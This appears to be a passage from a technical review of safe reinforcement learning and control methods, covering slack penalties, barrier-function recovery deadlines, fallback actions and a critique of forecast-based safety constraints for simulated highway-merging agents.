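The weight q rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. At q = 0.5, the agent takes the action halfway between the policy's proposal and the fallback, and the variance of its random exploration falls to a quarter. This makes learning smoother, and the method worked on a real cart balancing a pole. But a blend of a safe action and an unsafe one may be unsafe. If the policy proposes swerving right around an obstacle and the fallback is to swerve left, the halfway action is to drive straight at it. The paper's formula for q assumes that the safety margin changes roughly linearly between the two actions, which is false here.

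### Relaxing the rule at a penalty

A planner that minimises a cost J under the rule g ≥ h has no solution if every plan breaks the rule. Engineers often add a slack variable ε ≥ 0, which relaxes the rule to g ≥ h − ε, and have the planner minimise

J + w_1·ε + w_2·ε²

The weights w_1 and w_2 set the penalty for breaking the rule. Suppose a vehicle has a target speed of 3, with a penalty of (u − 3)² for travelling at speed u, but the rule limits its speed to 1.

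| Penalty | Chosen speed |
|---|---|
| w_1 = 2, w_2 = 0 | 2 |
| w_1 = 4, w_2 = 0 | 1 |
| w_1 = 0, w_2 = 4 | 1.4 |
| w_1 = 0, w_2 = 99 | 1.02 |

A large enough linear penalty makes the vehicle obey the rule whenever it can. If its brakes can slow it only to 1.5, the planner with w_1 = 4 chooses 1.5. With only a quadratic penalty, the vehicle always breaks the rule slightly, because a very small violation adds almost no penalty. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a sufficiently large linear penalty allows violations only when the original problem has no solution.

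*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this combination as hard safety when feasible and soft safety otherwise. It recommends hard rules where a single violation would be catastrophic and soft ones where the system can recover.

The penalty for a violation can also depend on uncertainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a filter that allows a larger violation when the learned estimate of safety is less certain. With its other constants set to 1, the filter makes the full correction to an unsafe action when the uncertainty is 0, but only half of it when the uncertainty is 1. By contrast, an agent that relies on lower bounds becomes more cautious as uncertainty grows.

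#### Slack does not bring the agent back

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that a planner with slack always has a solution but may never return to safety. Suppose its best plan breaks the rule by 0.5 at a state two steps ahead. At the next step, the agent can reuse the rest of the plan, which still breaks the rule by 0.5 at that state, so the total violation doesn't have to fall.

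Wabersich and Zeilinger address this by making the rule stricter for states further ahead, for example by 0.1 per step. The state two steps ahead then needs a slack of 0.7, but only 0.6 at the next step, when it is one step ahead. The reused plan therefore needs less slack than before, and the best new plan needs no more than the reused one. They prove that, with a further condition on the last state of each plan, an agent that starts within a certain region converges to the states from which it has a fully safe plan.

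Their theorem doesn't limit how long the return takes, and it assumes that the rule doesn't change. If conditions made the state in the example 0.1 less safe at each step, its slack would stay at 0.7, and the argument would fail. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) guarantees a similar gradual return for linear systems. It notes that filters based on a precomputed safe set usually can't recover once the system has left the set.

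Deciding in advance which constraints the agent may break can help when constraints change. The controller in *Robust Closed-Form Control for MIMO Nonlinear Systems* (2025) relaxes soft constraints when they conflict with hard ones. It restores the soft constraints in finite time once the conflict has permanently ended, although deadlocks can prevent this.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) lets a system break a soft constraint for at most Q time units on the way to its target, so the method can verify success from more starting states. For a rover, the hard constraint could be keeping a minimum battery charge and the soft constraint could be staying in sunlight, with Q as the maximum number of hours it may spend in the dark.

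### Choosing the least risky action

An agent that can estimate the risk of each action can always choose the least risky one, even if its risk is above the limit. This rule needs no prepared fallback, but it accounts only for the risk of the next action. Suppose one action carries a 10% risk of failure now and leads to a state with a 50% risk at the next step. Another carries a 20% risk now and leads to a refuge with no further risk. An agent following the rule takes the first action, which gives it a 45% chance of avoiding failure in both steps, although the second would give it 80%.

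The recovery policies of Lamarre and colleagues avoid this mistake by minimising risk over the whole drive, but they need a map of future sunlight and a model of the rover's faults.

### Returning by a deadline

If the agent can survive outside the safe set for a while, it can plan when to return. Several control papers from 2026 develop this idea, including one on shrinking tubes by Gadginmath and colleagues. They describe safety with a single number, b = g − h, which is negative outside the safe set.

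A common recovery rule makes b rise at a rate proportional to its distance from zero. The rise slows down as b approaches zero, so the agent gets ever closer to the safe set without reaching it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, solve this by aiming for a value r above zero:

db/dt ≥ k·(r − b)

If b starts at b_0, the agent returns by time t_f as long as

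r ≥ (r − b_0)·e^(−k·t_f)

Suppose b_0 = −3 and the agent has 6 seconds. With r = 1, k must be at least 0.23, so b has to rise by about 0.92 per second at the start. With r = 3, k can be 0.12 and the initial rate is about 0.69 per second. The paper derives a condition for checking whether the agent's control limits allow the required rate.

In a simulation with four obstacles, a robot reached its target region within 6 seconds from all ten random starting positions. In a separate comparison, a robot using an older finite-time method hit an obstacle. The target region didn't move, and Li and colleagues leave for future work the possible conflicts between returning on time and avoiding obstacles.

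#### Returning exactly on time

A method that guarantees an agent's return to the safe set by a deadline may bring it back much earlier, which can require needlessly hard braking. In *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026) choose a curve γ(t) that rises from b_0 to zero at the deadline and make b follow it exactly. The designer can pick the curve that takes the least effort or best fits the control limits.

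In one simulation, a car is 20 metres behind another but should be 36 metres behind at its current speed, so b, the actual gap minus the required gap, starts at −16. The car has 15 seconds to get back to a safe distance. The exact-time method used about 25% less control effort than one finite-time method and about 65% less than another.

Chen and colleagues also simulated automated vehicles at a roundabout. Vehicles sometimes enter a section so close to the merging point that they break the spacing rule from the start. One controller then brakes as hard as its rules allow, while the others plan a way back to the required spacing. The table gives the average number of time steps per vehicle in which every merging order involved a conflict.

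| Traffic | Hard braking | Older finite-time method | Exact-time method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Unbalanced | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Heavy | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A planned return was clearly better than hard braking as a fallback, but the exact-time method had no advantage over the older one in heavy traffic and didn't eliminate the conflicts. Its slack variable lets a vehicle get ahead of the recovery curve but not fall behind it, so slack can't help if the brakes are too weak.

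This approach suits rules with a safety buffer. At the roundabout, the deadline is when the other vehicle is due to reach the merging point, so a vehicle that is too close beforehand can still avoid a collision. The approach can't help a rover whose battery is already flat. Changing conditions make the return harder. Raising g steadily from −3 to zero in 6 seconds requires an increase of 0.5 per second. If the environment lowers g by 0.1 per second, the agent's own movement has to contribute 0.6 per second.

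### Becoming more cautious before a change

An agent may be able to avoid these choices if it acts before its safe set becomes empty. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, from July 2026, Timothy Tomashevskiy proposes comparing the speed of change with the speed at which the agent can adapt. His method, ASASC-NS, works as follows:

1. A neural network summarises current conditions, such as traffic density and how aggressively others drive, as a list of numbers called the context.
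2. Another network forecasts the context ten updates ahead. The distance between the forecast and the current context is the expected shift, A.
3. The designer estimates the agent's recovery capacity, C, from training. C is a high quantile of the shifts after which the agent brought its violations back to an acceptable level in time.
4. The agent calculates ρ = A / C. If ρ is above 1, the expected change is larger than C.
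5. The agent permits only actions whose estimated risk is at most τ_0 − λ·max(0, ρ − 1), where τ_0 is the normal limit and λ sets how quickly it tightens.

If the learned policy proposes an action above the limit, a shield replaces it with the permitted action with the lowest risk. If no action is permitted, the agent uses a fallback. The method can also reduce the reward for risky actions when ρ is above 1, so that the policy learns to avoid them.

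The estimate of C can be too high because it leaves out the shifts from which the agent failed to recover. Suppose the agent recovered from nine of ten shifts of size 1 but only three of ten shifts of size 3. The recovered shifts are nine 1s and three 3s, so their 90th percentile, C, is 3. The agent would then treat a shift of size 3 as manageable, even though it failed to recover from seven of the ten shifts of that size.

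#### The merging experiment

Tomashevskiy tested four variants in a simulation of a car merging onto a highway, with 10 random seeds and 20,000 training steps each. Traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at each step. The table gives the percentage of steps with a safety violation.

| Variant | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000-step period | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change |
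|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Adjusted reward only | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Shield only | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Both | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

The full method had about 36% fewer violations than the baseline in the first 1,000 steps after a change. Its advantage over the shield alone was within the margin of error, and the shield alone did better on the other two measures.

The experiment provides little evidence about recovery from a single change, because conditions changed every two steps on average. The 1,000 steps after one change included about 500 more changes, which may be why the baseline's violation rate was almost the same in the early and late periods.

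Some of the figures also contradict the paper's definitions. The worst 1,000-step period must have a violation rate at least as high as the average of the other such periods in the same run, but the reported rate is lower for both the adjusted-reward and shield-only variants. At least some of the results must have been calculated differently than described. The paper doesn't report how well the car performed its task or how often it needed the fallback.

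### How tightening can empty the set

A stricter limit can cause the problem it was meant to prevent. Suppose τ_0 = 0.5, λ = 0.2, and the agent has two actions with estimated risks of 0.35 and 0.4.

| ρ | Risk limit | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | both |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | both |
| 1.75 | 0.35 | the one with risk 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.3 | none |

At ρ = 2, the fallback takes over, although neither action has become riskier. The paper's list of settings describes the fallback as a "conservative lowest-risk action". If that means the less risky of these two, the agent takes the one with a risk of 0.35, which is above the new limit but was permitted under the old one. If the fallback is to brake, and braking in fast traffic has a risk of 0.45, the tighter limit has made the agent less safe.

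The formula also has no lower bound, so the limit is negative above ρ = 3.5, and even an action with no risk would fail the test. The agent is therefore certain to need its fallback when it expects the largest changes, and the fallback may be least reliable then.

A designer could stop tightening the limit before it rules out every action, or have the agent head for a refuge when ρ is high, while some actions are still permitted. Tightening the limit alone makes the agent refuse more actions without giving it any new ones.

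### Other methods that forecast the danger

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), published in May, had already used the ratio ρ in LILAC+, which combines it with two other constraints. One adjusts requirements, such as the distance to the car in front, as traffic conditions change. The other divides a total safety budget among the remaining steps. For example, if the agent may incur a total safety cost of 10 over the next 100 steps, it may normally incur 0.1 per step, and less when the forecast is bad.

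An action has to satisfy all three constraints, so any one of them can leave the agent with no permitted action. Past mistakes also count against the agent's safety budget, and once that budget is used up, only actions with no safety cost are permitted.

Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on the same merging task, in 30 runs from 10 seeds.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
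| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints alone prevented 97% of the violations. LILAC+ prevented about two-thirds of the rest but earned 8% less reward. It read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them from its sensors.

The safety guarantee for LILAC+ assumes that the agent has at least one safe action or a feasible fallback. Tomashevskiy lists the lack of a feasible fallback as one way the method can fail, and says that fallback feasibility needs deeper analysis.

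*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, September 2026) describes a driving agent that forecasts traffic conditions several steps ahead and uses conformal prediction to allow for errors in the forecast. The agent simulates possible sequences of actions and accepts only those that keep enough distance from other vehicles throughout, even under the worst conditions in the forecast range. If no sequence passes, the car brakes and stays in its lane.

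The paper compares versions of the method on the merging task, with a 30% chance that conditions change between one episode and the next.

| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety method | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint based on current conditions | 2.74% |
| Forecast without conformal prediction | 2.03% |
| Full method | 0.21% |

Allowing for errors in the forecast cut collisions by about 90%, the largest proportional improvement in the table. However, the results come from only three random seeds. Traffic conditions stayed the same within each episode, so the test didn't show what happens when the safe set shrinks during a manoeuvre.

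The method also reduced the collision rate on other simulated roads, from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack. The published highway rates, 11.76% and 0.34%, match the averages of the paper's main merging results, so the highway row may be mislabelled. The paper leaves a detailed study of how often the safety filter intervenes to future work.

All three papers rely on the same driving simulator. They provide some evidence that adapting constraints can reduce violations, but they don't show how often the agent runs out of permitted actions or whether its fallback is safe.

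### What makes a fallback safe?

A fallback also needs a safety certificate, which can expire when conditions change. An agent whose fallback is to wait in place may therefore have to move to a better refuge while it still has a certified route there.

A reliable fallback must be available from the agent's current state, stay safe at every step under all the changes the designer considers possible, and end somewhere the agent can remain safe for as long as necessary. The emergency manoeuvres of Pek and Althoff meet these conditions if other drivers obey the traffic rules. Braking in lane meets them only if the drivers behind can also stop.

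An agent with such a fallback has the safe plan that recursive feasibility requires, so it always has at least one safe action. But a fallback that works now may not work later. The hibernating rover's charge, for example, lasts through a long shadow only if the rover reaches its refuge early enough.
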